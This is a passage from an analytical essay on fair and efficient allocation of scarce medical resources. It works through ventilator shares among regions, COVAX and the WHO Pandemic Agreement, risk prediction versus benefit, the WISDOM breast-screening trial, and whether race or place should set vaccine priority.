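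Broad classes can also bring back the original problem. Suppose a rich country and a poor one each have 5,000 old people, and there are 5,000 doses to divide between them. An old person's risk of dying is 10% in the rich country and 20% in the poor one, where hospitals are short of oxygen, and a dose halves the risk in both. If classes are based on age, the protocol gives each country 2,500 doses, which prevent 375 deaths in total. If they are based on risk, the poor country gets all 5,000 doses, which prevent 500 deaths.

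Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the European Union broke both conditions in 2021 by dividing doses among its members according to population. In week 12 of that year, 71.5% of health workers in Romania had completed their first course of vaccination, compared with 36.8% in Denmark. Nearly all Danish health workers had been vaccinated by the following January, so reluctance alone doesn't explain the gap. By week 22, Spain had completed enough vaccinations to cover all its health workers and everyone over 70, with about 2.6 million to spare. France had completed about 1.2 million too few to cover the same groups.

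These figures are weaker evidence against the population rule than they seem. They measure vaccinations carried out, not doses received, so a low figure could reflect a slow campaign or a small delivery. Denmark may also have chosen to vaccinate more old people before its health workers. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that Greece and France couldn't yet cover their over-70s, but by their own figures Greece could.) The figures do show that people with the same priority had very different chances of being vaccinated within one vaccine alliance.

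### A thousand ventilators for four regions

Territories differ in how many ventilators they already have as well as in who lives there. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Individual Triage*, imagine a country with 1,000 new ventilators to divide between four regions at the start of a pandemic.

| Region | Population | Ventilators it has | Patients at the peak | Shortage | Shortage per 100,000 people |
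|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 9.0 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| Deprived urban area | 10.5 million | 700 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 17.1 |
| Rural area | 5.5 million | 300 | 2,200 | 1,900 | 34.5 |
| Affluent younger city | 7.0 million | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 7.1 |

Dividing ventilators by population would send 172 to the rural area and 219 to the affluent city, though the rural area's shortage is nearly four times as large. Pugh and colleagues reject this rule, citing the real example of Bristol and Liverpool. The two cities have similar populations and had similar numbers of critical-care beds, but in May 2020 Liverpool had 292 Covid-19 cases per 100,000 people and Bristol had 125. They think sending both cities the same number of ventilators would have been a profound mistake.

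They say egalitarians should care whether a person in one region has the same chance of getting a ventilator as a person in another. They conclude that each region's share should be proportional to its shortage per head, which gives the rural area 49% of the new ventilators, the deprived area 25%, the capital 16% and the affluent city 10%.

But this doesn't give people the same chance. In the rural area, 1,900 patients are left over when the existing ventilators are full, and the 494 new machines give each of them a 26% chance of getting one. The chance is 20% in the affluent city, 16% in the capital and 14% in the deprived area.

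The mistake is to use a rate to decide how many machines a region gets. A large region and a small one with the same shortage per head would get the same number of ventilators, although the large one has more patients without one. The result also depends on where the boundaries are. If the government split the deprived area into two identical halves, each half would have the same shortage per head as the whole, and together they would get 394 ventilators instead of 245. (People who divide things evenly among whatever groups they see would make a similar mistake.)

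Dividing the ventilators in proportion to each region's total shortage avoids both problems. The regions are 5,200 ventilators short in total, so 1,000 new ones give every patient who would otherwise go without a 19% chance of getting one, wherever they live. The rural area gets about 37% of the machines, the deprived area 35%, the capital 19% and the affluent city 10%. Redrawing the boundaries changes nobody's chances. Pugh and colleagues calculate these shares but present them as a way to save the most lives, not as the egalitarian division.

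Even this rule equalises chances only among patients who don't get an existing machine. These machines are very unevenly spread, so someone who falls ill in the capital is still twice as likely to get a ventilator as someone in the rural area. The next table shows how many new ventilators each region gets under five rules and, in brackets, the chance that a patient there gets any ventilator, old or new.

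| Rule | Capital | Deprived area | Rural area | Affluent city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 281 (64%) | 328 (41%) | 172 (21%) | 219 (72%) |
| Shortage per head | 159 (58%) | 245 (38%) | 494 (36%) | 102 (60%) |
| Total shortage | 192 (60%) | 346 (42%) | 365 (30%) | 96 (60%) |
| Chances as equal as possible for all patients | 0 (50%) | 364 (43%) | 636 (43%) | 0 (50%) |
| Risk of going without as equal as possible for all residents | 0 (50%) | 28 (29%) | 972 (58%) | 0 (50%) |

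The fourth row gives the answer to the question that Pugh and colleagues say egalitarians should ask. The capital and the affluent city can already treat half of their patients, and 1,000 machines are not quite enough to bring the other regions up to that level, so these two get nothing. The last row compares residents before anyone falls ill. A healthy person in the rural area is much more likely to need a ventilator and not get one, because the disease will be so common there. Equalising that risk would mean sending nearly all the machines to the rural area, which would leave patients in the deprived area with the worst chances.

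So "equal" can mean equal between regions, residents, all patients or patients without a bed, and the rural area's share ranges from 172 to 972 machines depending on the meaning. The fourth row seems the best choice for someone who wants to equalize chances, because a ventilator does not help a resident who never falls ill.

The rules save the same number of lives unless survival differs between regions. Under any of these rules, each region gets fewer machines than it lacks, so all 1,000 will be in use at the peak. If patients do equally well everywhere, another ventilator does the same good in any region that is still short of them, and the same number survive even if the government sends all 1,000 to the rural area. A planner who only wants to save lives would need some other reason to prefer shares in proportion to the shortage. One is uncertainty about the forecast, since a region that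 expects a large shortage is less likely to end up with idle machines.

Pugh and colleagues then adjust each region's shortage for how many of its patients survive and how long they need treatment. A hundred ventilators save 50 people in a region where 50% of patients survive and 40 where 40% do. If half the patients survive, a hundred ventilators save 100 people in a month when each patient needs two weeks of treatment, and 200 when each needs one week. The adjusted formula multiplies a region's shortage by its survival rate, then divides by the average length of stay and by the proportion of its current patients that the region can already treat.

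A region's share would be proportional to its score. This still doesn't save the most lives. Suppose half of the patients survive in the capital and 40% elsewhere, and the regions otherwise differ only in their shortages. Shares in proportion to shortage times survival give the capital 229 machines, and 423 people survive. Sending all 1,000 to the capital would save 500. The formula works like Broome's, in which stronger claims get more and weaker claims still get something. That may be a good compromise, but 77 fewer people survive in this case, and a government that called it "saving the most lives" would be hiding that loss.

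Pugh and colleagues give good reasons not to concentrate machines in this way. Survival rates may only become clear when it is too late to use them. They can also mislead. In an invented example, the region of Openshire tries to treat everyone who might benefit, while Closedbury admits only those with the best chances. Openshire fills up sooner and a larger share of its patients die, but Closedbury's higher survival rate is no reason to send it more ventilators. The remedy is to compare similar patients, such as people in their sixties without other serious illnesses. A region's patients may also do badly because the region is poor or because earlier governments underfunded its hospitals. Pugh and colleagues suggest it may be doubly unjust to give such a region fewer ventilators. They also limit each region to the number of machines it has staff to run.

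They still think the government should first work out which division would save the most lives, and depart from it for fairness only if it knows how many more people would die as a result.

Some of the conflict disappears if machines or patients can move. If the epidemic reaches the rural area first, the government can send ventilators there and move the spare ones later. Patients can also travel, as they did in 2020, when German hospitals took patients from Italy and France.

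### Vaccine for a fifth of every country

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among countries. WHO planned to send doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20% of its people, and only then to consider how badly each country was threatened.

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), a group of 19 ethicists and health experts, objected that giving identical shares to countries with equal populations doesn't treat them equally, because they can face very different dangers. They proposed the Fair Priority Model, which rests on three values: benefiting people and limiting harm, giving priority to the disadvantaged, and equal moral concern for every individual. In the first of its three phases, doses go where each one would prevent the loss of the most years of life. In the second, poverty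 and economic damage also count, and in the third the priority is stopping transmission.

If the two groups in the vaccine example were two countries, the objection would be correct. Dividing doses by population would then give the groups equal shares, and would prevent 300 deaths when 500 were preventable. But the first phase counts years of life, so it would send the doses to the low-risk country if people there had many more years left to live.

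But no real country contains only high-risk people or only low-risk people. In the example with an older and a younger country, suppose there are 4,000 doses, enough for 20% of everyone. Each country gets 2,000 and has at least 2,000 high-risk people, so every dose goes to someone at high risk. The doses prevent 200 deaths, the most that 4,000 doses can prevent. Dividing doses by population prevents as many deaths as possible until the younger country has more doses than high-risk people. It still treats people unequally, since a high-risk person is certain to get a dose in the younger country and has only a 25% chance in the older one.

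This is probably the best reply to the Fair Priority Model, and a 2021 model by Hogan and colleagues supports it. They looked for the division of two billion doses between countries that would prevent the most deaths, and found that shares in proportion to population came close. A planner who cares only about total deaths prevented could therefore use the simpler rule and prevent almost as many, as long as countries vaccinate their most vulnerable people first.

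Another reply is that planners may not know which countries will be in most danger when the doses arrive. Countries have to order and ship vaccine months ahead, and a country with few cases when the agency decides may have many by then. A population count is also much easier to agree on than a forecast. Shares by population give every government something, which matters when the scheme depends on the governments of rich countries to pay for it. But these are reasons to use population as a substitute for risk when risk is hard to measure or agree on. They don't answer the objection when everybody can see that one country is in much greater danger.

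Emanuel also rejected sharing vaccine according to how many old people and health workers each country has. In Lab News' *Ensuring ‘fair and equitable’ distribution of COVID-19 vaccines*, he points out that poorer countries have fewer of both per head, so the rule means "giving a lot of vaccine to rich countries".

The Priority-Equality protocol has this effect when the priority classes are old people and health workers. In the example with 10,000 doses, it sends 8,000 to the older country. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge the problem with prioritizing health workers, since a country with many of them is already better placed to cope with an epidemic. They add that giving such countries a larger share might make an alliance more acceptable to the governments that pay most of its cost.

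This effect isn't obviously unfair. If two old women have the same risk of dying and would gain the same from a dose, the one in a rich country shouldn't have a smaller chance of getting one just because she has many old neighbours. People who complain that rich countries get too much are comparing countries, but equal moral concern is supposed to be for individuals. Emanuel and colleagues could defend the complaint by saying that the women's risks aren't really the same, because the one in the poor country can't count on a hospital bed. Or they could rely on their second value and say that people who are worse off in other ways should come first. Both answers are reasonable, and both favour poor people in rich countries as well as poor countries.

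Neither rule governed most of the supply, because rich countries bought their doses directly from manufacturers. Madani (2026) reports in *Best Practices in Global Vaccination Roll-Out to Reduce Health Inequity* that by the end of 2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given at least one dose per person on average. Lower-middle-income countries had given one for every three people, and low-income countries one for every 25. More than 40 countries had not reached 20% coverage. The difference between shares by population and shares under the Fair Priority Model was small compared with these gaps.

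Fairer sharing alone would not have closed the gap. Madani cites modelling that found a worldwide roll-out starting 100 days after scientists sequenced the virus could have saved over 8 million lives by the end of 2021, mainly in lower-middle-income countries. More investment in manufacturing and health systems would have saved about 3 million more.

### Rules for the next pandemic

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, which WHO (2025) says is meant to address gaps in how the world prevents, prepares for and responds to health emergencies. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20% of what they produce during a pandemic, as they produce it. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices, and WHO would distribute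 the doses according to public health need.

The agreement's 20% differs from COVAX's. COVAX aimed to cover 20% of each country's population, which is a rule of equal shares between countries. The agreement sets aside 20% of the supply and distributes it by need, with no rule for the other 80%.

How much good this does depends on where the people at high risk live. Suppose again that the two groups in the vaccine example are countries, and that the high-risk country is poor. Without an agreement, the low-risk country buys all 10,000 doses, which prevent 100 deaths. If WHO sends 2,000 of them to the high-risk country, the total rises to 180. Dividing the doses by population would prevent 300. If the high-risk country were the rich one, it would buy all the doses, which would happen to prevent the most deaths.

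An existing framework for pandemic influenza sets a precedent for sharing by need. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), who work at WHO, describe it in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*. Legally binding contracts give WHO a proportion of vaccine production in real time, and it must allocate the doses according to public health risk and need. Rawlings and colleagues argue that people without access would then not be last to receive vaccine, whatever their country's income. "Risk and need" still leaves a lot to decide, because "need" can mean many things.

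The Pandemic Agreement isn't in force. It cannot open for signature until member states agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and benefits. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. This would give countries a claim to vaccines based on what they contribute, as well as any claim based on need.

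Negotiators have disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report. The September 2026 round ended without consensus on the provisions it discussed (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The states say they intend to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

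A commission set up by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet* has estimated deaths in a future influenza pandemic. Githinji Gitahi, who runs the charity Amref Health Africa, reports its figures in *Eerlijker vaccins delen kan in rijke landen levens kosten*. By these estimates, faster vaccine development could cut deaths from 58.5 million to 23.9 million. Dividing the vaccine by population instead of purchasing power would save another 2.7 million lives, but deaths in high-income countries would rise from 2.4 million to 3.9 million.

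If these figures all compare the same two scenarios, deaths in the rest of the world would fall by 4.2 million, from 21.5 million to 17.3 million. For every extra death in a rich country, there would be 2.8 fewer elsewhere. Dividing by population would therefore save more lives than dividing by purchasing power, as well as being more equal, but the figures don't show how it compares with sharing by risk. They suggest that faster development would save about 13 times as many lives as fairer sharing.

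Gitahi thinks rich countries should accept the extra deaths, because everyone eventually suffers when countries fall back on self-interest in a health crisis. That argument is harder to make when the figures show that more people in rich countries die if their governments share. The simpler and better argument is that 4.2 million deaths are worse than 1.5 million.

A government could answer that it isn't an impartial distributor, because it owes its citizens the vaccine they have paid for. Taurek's army doctor is in a similar position, since the drug belongs to the army and is for its soldiers. But even a doctor with duties to one side may have some duties to others, and Parfit's point about David applies here too. David may save himself because he would otherwise lose his life. A low-risk citizen of a rich country who waits for a dose faces only a small extra risk, so it is harder to justify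 vaccinating that person before a nurse or an old person abroad. The case for putting citizens first is much stronger for the rich country's own old people, who are in as much danger as those abroad.

Dividing doses between countries by population doesn't guarantee that they reach the people who need them within each country. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, describes the commission's studies of 20 countries, which found that many had failed to protect the people who most needed protection. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number couldn't get vaccinated. As part of the population, they would have increased Indonesia's share of the world's doses without receiving any themselves.

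## How well risk must be known, and which traits may stand for it

Sending more vaccine to the people at highest risk helps only if officials can tell who those people are. In the vaccine example they always can, because everyone belongs to a labelled group. Real officials work from incomplete records, and sometimes know only a person's age or address. There is an old argument that officials who know nothing useful about people's risk should divide resources equally, even if all they want is the greatest total benefit.

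### Lerner's argument for equal shares

The economist Abba Lerner made the argument about income in *The Economics of Control* (1944). Each extra pound gives a person less satisfaction than the one before, but nobody can measure whose satisfaction would grow most. Starting from equal incomes, an official who moves money from one person to another is as likely to move it the wrong way as the right way. Because of diminishing returns, a wrong move loses more than a right move gains. Someone who wants the greatest total satisfaction should therefore "divide income on an equalitarian basis". (Lerner accepted that this would have to compromise with incentives, which affect how much income there is to divide.)

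In the nursing example, with its curves 10(1 − e^−x) and 2(1 − e^−y), the best split of two units gives 1.80 to the high-risk group and 0.20 to the other. This prevents 871 deaths, 112 more than the 759 prevented under equal shares. If a clerk mixed up the two groups' files, the high-risk group would get 0.20 units and the nurses would prevent only 344 deaths, over 400 fewer than under equal shares.

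If the labels are right with probability p, the unequal split prevents 871p + 344(1 − p) deaths on average. This exceeds 759 only if p is above about 79%. If the labels are no better than a coin toss, the average is 608.

But an authority that is 70% sure of its labels shouldn't ignore them. The 79% applies to officials who act as if they were certain, and they could choose a milder split instead. On average, the group labelled high-risk now has the curve (2 + 8p)(1 − e^−x), and the other has (10 − 8p)(1 − e^−y). Making the slopes equal gives

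x − y = the natural logarithm of (2 + 8p)/(10 − 8p).

| Chance that the labels are right | Deaths prevented, split of 1.80 / 0.20 | Best split for that chance | Deaths prevented, best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 608 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 759 |
| 60% | 660 | 1.13 / 0.87 | 762 |
| 80% | 766 | 1.42 / 0.58 | 795 |
| 90% | 818 | 1.59 / 0.41 | 827 |
| 100% | 871 | 1.80 / 0.20 | 871 |

Lerner's argument supports exactly equal shares only when officials know nothing. With slightly better knowledge, the best split is slightly unequal, but at 60% it prevents only three or four more deaths than equal shares, which may not justify the extra administrative work.

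The argument also depends on diminishing returns. In the vaccine example, each dose does as much good as the last, so moving doses to the wrong group loses exactly as many lives as moving them to the right group saves. Giving every dose to the group labelled high-risk prevents 100 + 400p deaths on average, where p is the probability that the labels are right. This beats equal shares whenever the labels are more likely to be right than wrong. If they are equally likely to be right or wrong, both options prevent 300 deaths on average, and the only advantage of equal shares is that 300 is certain. With increasing returns, the argument favours unequal shares instead, as the example of the two identical towns shows.

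### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

The labels in Lerner's argument concern who would gain more, but most prediction tools estimate who is in more danger. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, discuss the difference for automated systems in courts, hospitals and welfare offices. They write Y(0) for what happens to a person without help, Y(1) for what happens with it, and X for what officials know about the person. Then

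baseline risk = E[Y(0) | X], and the effect of helping = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X],

where E means the average over people with the same X. Officials commonly help everyone whose predicted risk is above some threshold. This does the most good only if the people at highest risk are also the people whom the help affects most.

Risk and benefit are linked in the vaccine example, but in the transplant example even a perfect prediction of who will die without a liver would give the surgeons no information about who would gain most from one.

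Liu and colleagues compare someone deciding whether to take an umbrella with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The first person needs only a weather forecast, since everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. The doctor has to know what the drug will do for this patient, and predicting how ill the patient will get isn't enough. Some social programmes may also need only a prediction. Researchers in Los Angeles, for example, predict who is about to become homeless so that the county can offer them money, and that prediction is enough if the money nearly always works.

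Help for unemployed people seems to be more like the drug. One American programme gave people claiming unemployment benefits a score from 1 to 20 for how long they were likely to stay on them, and required those with high scores to attend training and job services. In a 2003 study that Liu and colleagues discuss, Black and his co-authors improved the predictions but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions of risk would not have made such a programme more effective.

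Courts have used risk in the same way. For a time Cook County, which includes Chicago, recommended supervised release, such as electronic monitoring, for defendants whose predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime was high enough. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented missed court dates somewhat better among riskier defendants, so risk partly indicated who would benefit. They also estimate that it worked better on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic ones. A risk threshold would therefore put some people under surveillance that did little good and leave out others who would have responded better. Liu and colleagues think these estimates are too rough to base a policy on, but that officials who want to watch riskier people more closely should defend this as a moral choice rather than assume it is efficient.

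Institutions have a good practical reason to predict risk rather than benefit, because benefit is much harder to estimate. Nobody can observe the same person both with help and without it, so researchers need either a randomised trial or a convincing reason to think that the people who got help were otherwise like those who didn't. A prioritarian might also want to help the people in most danger even if they gain a little less than others would.

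Risk is often hard to predict. Liu and colleagues mention a widely used hospital warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In a competition to predict events such as evictions and layoffs from detailed surveys of families, complex models did about as well as simple ones that used a few well-chosen facts. Past data can also mislead. Some American health programmes choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, because insurers already record costs. But a person who can't get to a doctor costs less than someone equally ill who can, and so looks healthier.

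### Strict ranking or weighted shares

Officials who have a score must still decide how strongly it should affect who gets the resource. Moon and Guha (2026) compare two allocation rules in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets the resource before anyone in the next, and people in the category where the supply runs out have equal chances of getting what is left. Under weighted shares, every category gets a fixed fraction of the supply.

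They illustrate the absolute and relative gaps with the people in a North American city's homeless shelters in October 2024. Suppose there is permanent housing for 5% of them and families come before single adults. Refugees are more likely than other people in the shelters to be there as families, so 5.5% of refugees get housing and 4.4% of the others do. Officials might think this gap of about one percentage point is small, but a refugee's chance is 26% higher. If families get 70% of the housing and single adults get 30%, the refugee's chance is 13% higher. The relative gap under strict ranking is largest when there is least to share. It can also change a lot when the chances change slightly. If one group has a 40% chance and another has a 1% chance, adding one point to each leaves the gap at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20.

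Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to how people in the queue experience the system. That may be true, but their example doesn't show that the city treats people with similar needs differently, because they compare the average chances of two groups and don't measure anyone's need. A refugee family has the same chance as any other family under either rule.

Strict ranking does, however, treat similar people differently at the cut-off. If two people have the same need but an imprecise score puts one just above the line and the other just below it, the first is certain to get help and the second gets nothing. Weighted shares make this mistake less harmful, because the person below the line keeps some chance. But they can also do less good overall, which Moon and Guha leave out because they don't model how much good the resource does. With only 1,000 doses in the vaccine example, strict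 ranking would prevent 50 deaths, and weighted shares in the ratio of five to one would prevent 43. The case for weighted shares is therefore strongest where the scores are least reliable, and a lottery among people with nearly equal scores would have much the same effect.

### Screening by risk: the WISDOM trial

A large randomised trial has compared uniform shares with shares by risk. In many countries, whether a woman is offered a mammogram depends mostly on her age. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, reported the results of the WISDOM trial in December 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74, about half to a mammogram every year and half to screening according to risk. In the second group, they estimated each woman's risk from her genes, breast density, family history and other facts, and gave her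 one of four recommendations.

| Risk group | Share of women | Recommended screening | Invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (a risk of at least 6% over five years, or a high-risk gene variant) | 2% | Mammogram and MRI scan, alternating every six months | 1,279 |
| Elevated (mostly the riskiest for their age) | 8% | Mammogram every year | 428 |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years | 233 |
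| Lowest (in their 40s, with a risk below 1.3% over five years) | 27% | None until age 50 or until their risk rises | 169 |

The estimates sorted women well. As the last column shows, the group with the highest estimated risk had more than seven times as many invasive cancers as the group with the lowest.

Over about five years, doctors found 21 advanced cancers (stage IIB or above) in the risk-based half and 31 in the annual half, or 30 and 48 per 100,000 women a year. The trial was designed to show that screening by risk was "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin, here 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year. This was a generous margin, since even twice the annual half's rate would have fallen within it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 40 fewer advanced cancers to four more, which is well within the margin. Because the interval includes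 zero, the trial didn't show that screening by risk prevents advanced cancers. The university's announcement, *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), went further and said that it can lower the chance of them.

The researchers also hoped that women at low risk would have fewer unnecessary biopsies, but they found no fall. The risk-based half had 1,029 biopsies and the annual half 943, a difference that could be due to chance. The risk-based half had 8% fewer mammograms per year but about 50% more MRI scans.

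In the early years 45% to 60% of women followed the recommendations, and later only 20% to 30% did. Women who were supposed to have fewer mammograms, or none, had more than recommended, and women in the annual group didn't go every year. If everyone had followed the plan, the risk-based group would have had about 42 mammograms per 100 women a year and the annual group 100. The recorded figures were 43 and 47. The trial therefore compared two groups that had nearly the same number of mammograms, about one per woman every two years, but screening depended more on risk in the risk-based group.

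medwireNews' *Risk-based breast cancer screening noninferior to annual mammograms* reports an editorial by Nancy Baxter and Kelly Anne Phillips on Esserman and colleagues' trial. They thought the trial increased confidence that screening by risk is safe and feasible, but that similar behaviour in its two halves might hide a benefit or a harm. They also noted that only 4% of women at elevated risk took drugs to prevent cancer. The American College of Radiology was more critical. According to Allegretto, in *Study highlights risk-based breast cancer screening; ACR responds*, it objected to the poor adherence, to changes in the genetic score during the trial, and to a design that only recorded cancers of stage IIB or above. The last objection is mistaken, since Esserman and colleagues also reported earlier stages. For example, they reported 57 cancers of stage IIA or above in the risk-based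 half and 74 in the annual half.

The Society of Breast Imaging's *SBI Statement WISDOM Trial* calls the trial "contaminated and underpowered" and still recommends yearly mammograms from age 40 for women at average risk. But it also recommends that all women have their risk assessed, and that those at high risk have a yearly MRI scan as well. So the society agrees that women at high risk should get more than an equal share, but disputes whether women at low risk can safely have less.

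On that question, the trial gives limited support to screening by risk. It suggests that, for roughly the same number of mammograms, dividing them by risk is no worse than a uniform rule that women only half follow. It can't show how screening by risk compares with annual screening, because few women were actually screened every year. There were also only 52 advanced cancers in total, and 77% of the women were white and 77% had a college degree. MyPeBS, a similar European trial, should report in 2027.

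Women seemed to like screening by risk. Of about 18,000 who joined the study but declined to be randomised, 89% chose it. They had volunteered for a study of it, so other women might be less keen. In the colon cancer surveys, by contrast, everyone had the same risk.

### Age, race and risk scores

Most health services can't test everyone's genes before deciding who goes first, so they rely on traits that are easy to see or already on file. For Covid-19 the usual trait was age, which predicts who will die very well, but not equally well for everybody. In *Geographically-targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021) used death certificates from 2020 to estimate what share of each group's deaths vaccinating everyone aged 75 or over would have prevented. They left out health workers and people in long-term care, who already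 had priority.

| Group | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 65% |
| Asian | 61% | 32% |
| Black | 40% | 33% |
| Latino | 35% | 27% |

White Americans are older on average, and other groups died of Covid-19 at younger ages. In California, Latinos over 55 had a higher death rate than the state's population aged 65 to 69 but became eligible for vaccines later. *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies* argues that officials would save the most lives by ranking people by their chance of catching the disease multiplied by their chance of dying if they do. Age mostly reflects the chance of dying once infected, while jobs and crowded homes, which differ between racial groups, affect the chance of infection.

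Kipnis, Soltesz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Vaccination Strategies to Compare Efficient and Equitable Vaccine Allocation*, used the records of 3.2 million adult members of a Californian health system to build one score for the risk of infection and another for the risk of severe illness after infection. They then simulated vaccinating three-quarters of the members over eight months in different orders. One order, based on guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), began with essential workers.

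| Who goes first | Hospital admissions avoided | Hispanic members vaccinated | Black members vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2,645 | about 75% | about 75% |
| CDC phases | 4,085 | 95% | 74% |
| Oldest | 4,362 | 68% | 75% |
| Highest on both risk scores | 4,954 | 100% | 90% |

Of 675 deaths in hospital, the random order would have avoided 232 and the two scores together 505. The severity score alone would have avoided 535, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. The severity score did slightly better partly because Kipnis and colleagues used the two scores to rank people by their risk of hospital admission, so some people who were unlikely to be infected but very likely to die if they were had to wait. As with risk and benefit, the results depend on exactly what the score predicts.

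The comparison probably overstates how well the scores would work in practice, because the researchers built them from records that overlap with the months of the simulation. A real authority would have had to rely on an earlier wave. The infection score includes race and ethnicity, which is one reason the orders that use it reach Hispanic and Black members sooner. The CDC order uses it too, because the researchers had no list of essential workers and identified them by their infection scores. The severity score uses only age, sex and existing illnesses.

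Saving lives can conflict with treating racial groups equally, depending on what "equally" means. Stafford, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective Analysis of Equity-Based Optimization for COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation*, modelled Oregon in early 2021 with enough vaccine for 10% of its people. Dividing doses to prevent the most deaths cut deaths by 61% compared with a random allocation. Dividing them to make death rates as similar as possible between white people and everyone else in each age group cut deaths by only 16%. The relative gap between those death rates was widest among adults under 50, few of whom died, so the second plan sent doses to young people and left old people of every race unprotected.

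Wrigley-Field and colleagues found no such conflict because they called a plan unfair only if it put lower-risk people ahead of higher-risk people. Avoiding that also saves more lives. Even on Oregon's stricter standard, a plan that aimed at both goals cut deaths by 57% and the relative gap by 56%. With enough vaccine for 30% of people, the conflict almost disappeared.

### Should race count?

Zohny and colleagues distinguish two forms of affirmative action in health care. The weak form is meant to give everyone a fair chance under the existing criteria, for example by opening clinics in convenient places and checking doctors' decisions for bias. The strong form gives priority to members of a disadvantaged racial group. Few people object to the weak form, so the dispute is about the strong one.

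The best argument for strong priority treats race as evidence of risk. In the first phase of the pandemic in the United Kingdom, Black people died of Covid-19 at almost twice the rate of white people after adjusting for other risk factors. Zohny and colleagues propose "risk equivalence", under which people with the same risk get the same priority. If people aged 55 to 60 in one racial group are in as much danger as people aged 60 to 65 in the majority, both groups should be called at the same time. Utilitarians can accept this, as can anyone who thinks the strength of a person's claim depends on their risk, without believing that race matters in itself.

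A different argument, made by some critics of choosing patients by prognosis, appeals to past injustice. It could justify giving people more priority than their risk supports, which would lead to more deaths. Zohny and colleagues mostly limit such priority to close cases. When two patients with the same prognosis need one ventilator, they think it may be justifiable to choose the one from a disadvantaged group. They also suggest that a hospital using a triage score could adjust it by a point. A proposed British score ran up to 28, and patients above 8 would not have received intensive care. A one-point adjustment would help only patients near that cutoff, by making them eligible for intensive care.

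One objection is that race only correlates with the causes of risk, such as poverty, crowded housing and poor health, and that officials should use those instead. Zohny and colleagues reply that nobody knows exactly what all the causes are or has a record of them for each person. This reply is good in an emergency but weaker afterwards, when there is time to collect better data.

A more serious objection is that priority by race treats people as if they all had their group's average risk. Suppose officials in the vaccine example can't see anyone's risk, but can see a trait that 80% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people have. Giving all the doses to the 10,000 people with the trait prevents 420 deaths, compared with 300 under a lottery and 500 with perfect information. But the 2,000 high-risk people without the trait get no doses. Half of them would have gotten one under the lottery,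 so 50 more of them die. They could fairly complain that they were in as much danger as the people who went first.

The same complaint applies to any trait, including age, since some people of 60 are at higher risk than some people of 75. Zohny and colleagues accept that the rule would help some people who don't need it, and argue that using several traits together, such as race, age and existing illnesses, reduces the errors. Still, priority by age tends to even out over a lifetime because most people will be old at some point, whereas priority by race does not. Using race can also work against a group. The breast cancer model in the WISDOM trial includes race and ethnicity, and wherever a model predicts a lower risk for a group, its members will get less screening, including those whose own risk is high.

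Officials would also have to decide who belongs to each group, which is hard for people of mixed background and nearly impossible for an unconscious patient. Some people might suspect that doctors were using them to test a new vaccine. In the United States, priority by race might also fail a legal challenge. Stafford and colleagues, whose model divides people by race, say explicitly that they don't recommend allocating vaccine that way, and use race only because it is what the records contain.

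### Using place instead

Wrigley-Field and colleagues suggest giving earlier priority to people in deprived neighbourhoods, which is easier to defend in court. Vaccinating everyone aged 75 or over would have prevented about two-thirds of deaths in advantaged areas, but only 35% of deaths in deprived urban areas in California and 40% in Minnesota. Adding younger people from high-risk areas to each age band improved the match between priority and risk by 3% to 9%. Few people live in those areas, so the change brings only a small gain but also takes few doses away from anyone else.

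Place is only a partial substitute for race. In Minnesota, priority by place matched risk less well than priority for Black, Indigenous and other people of colour would have. In California it matched risk about as well as priority for those groups, but less well than priority for Latinos alone, and it barely changed the racial mix of those eligible. Some residents of deprived neighbourhoods are also at low risk, so the objection about averages applies to place too.

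The benefit depends on who comes forward to be vaccinated. Suppose California had opened vaccination to all adults in the 500 small areas with the highest death rates, alongside everyone in the state aged 65 to 69. If this had brought in only younger residents, the average death rate among those vaccinated would have been 8% lower than in the 65-to-69 group alone, so each dose would have prevented fewer deaths. If it had also raised vaccination among the areas' oldest residents by 50%, the rate would have been 17% higher. Those older residents were already eligible, but they needed a nearby clinic or a home visit.

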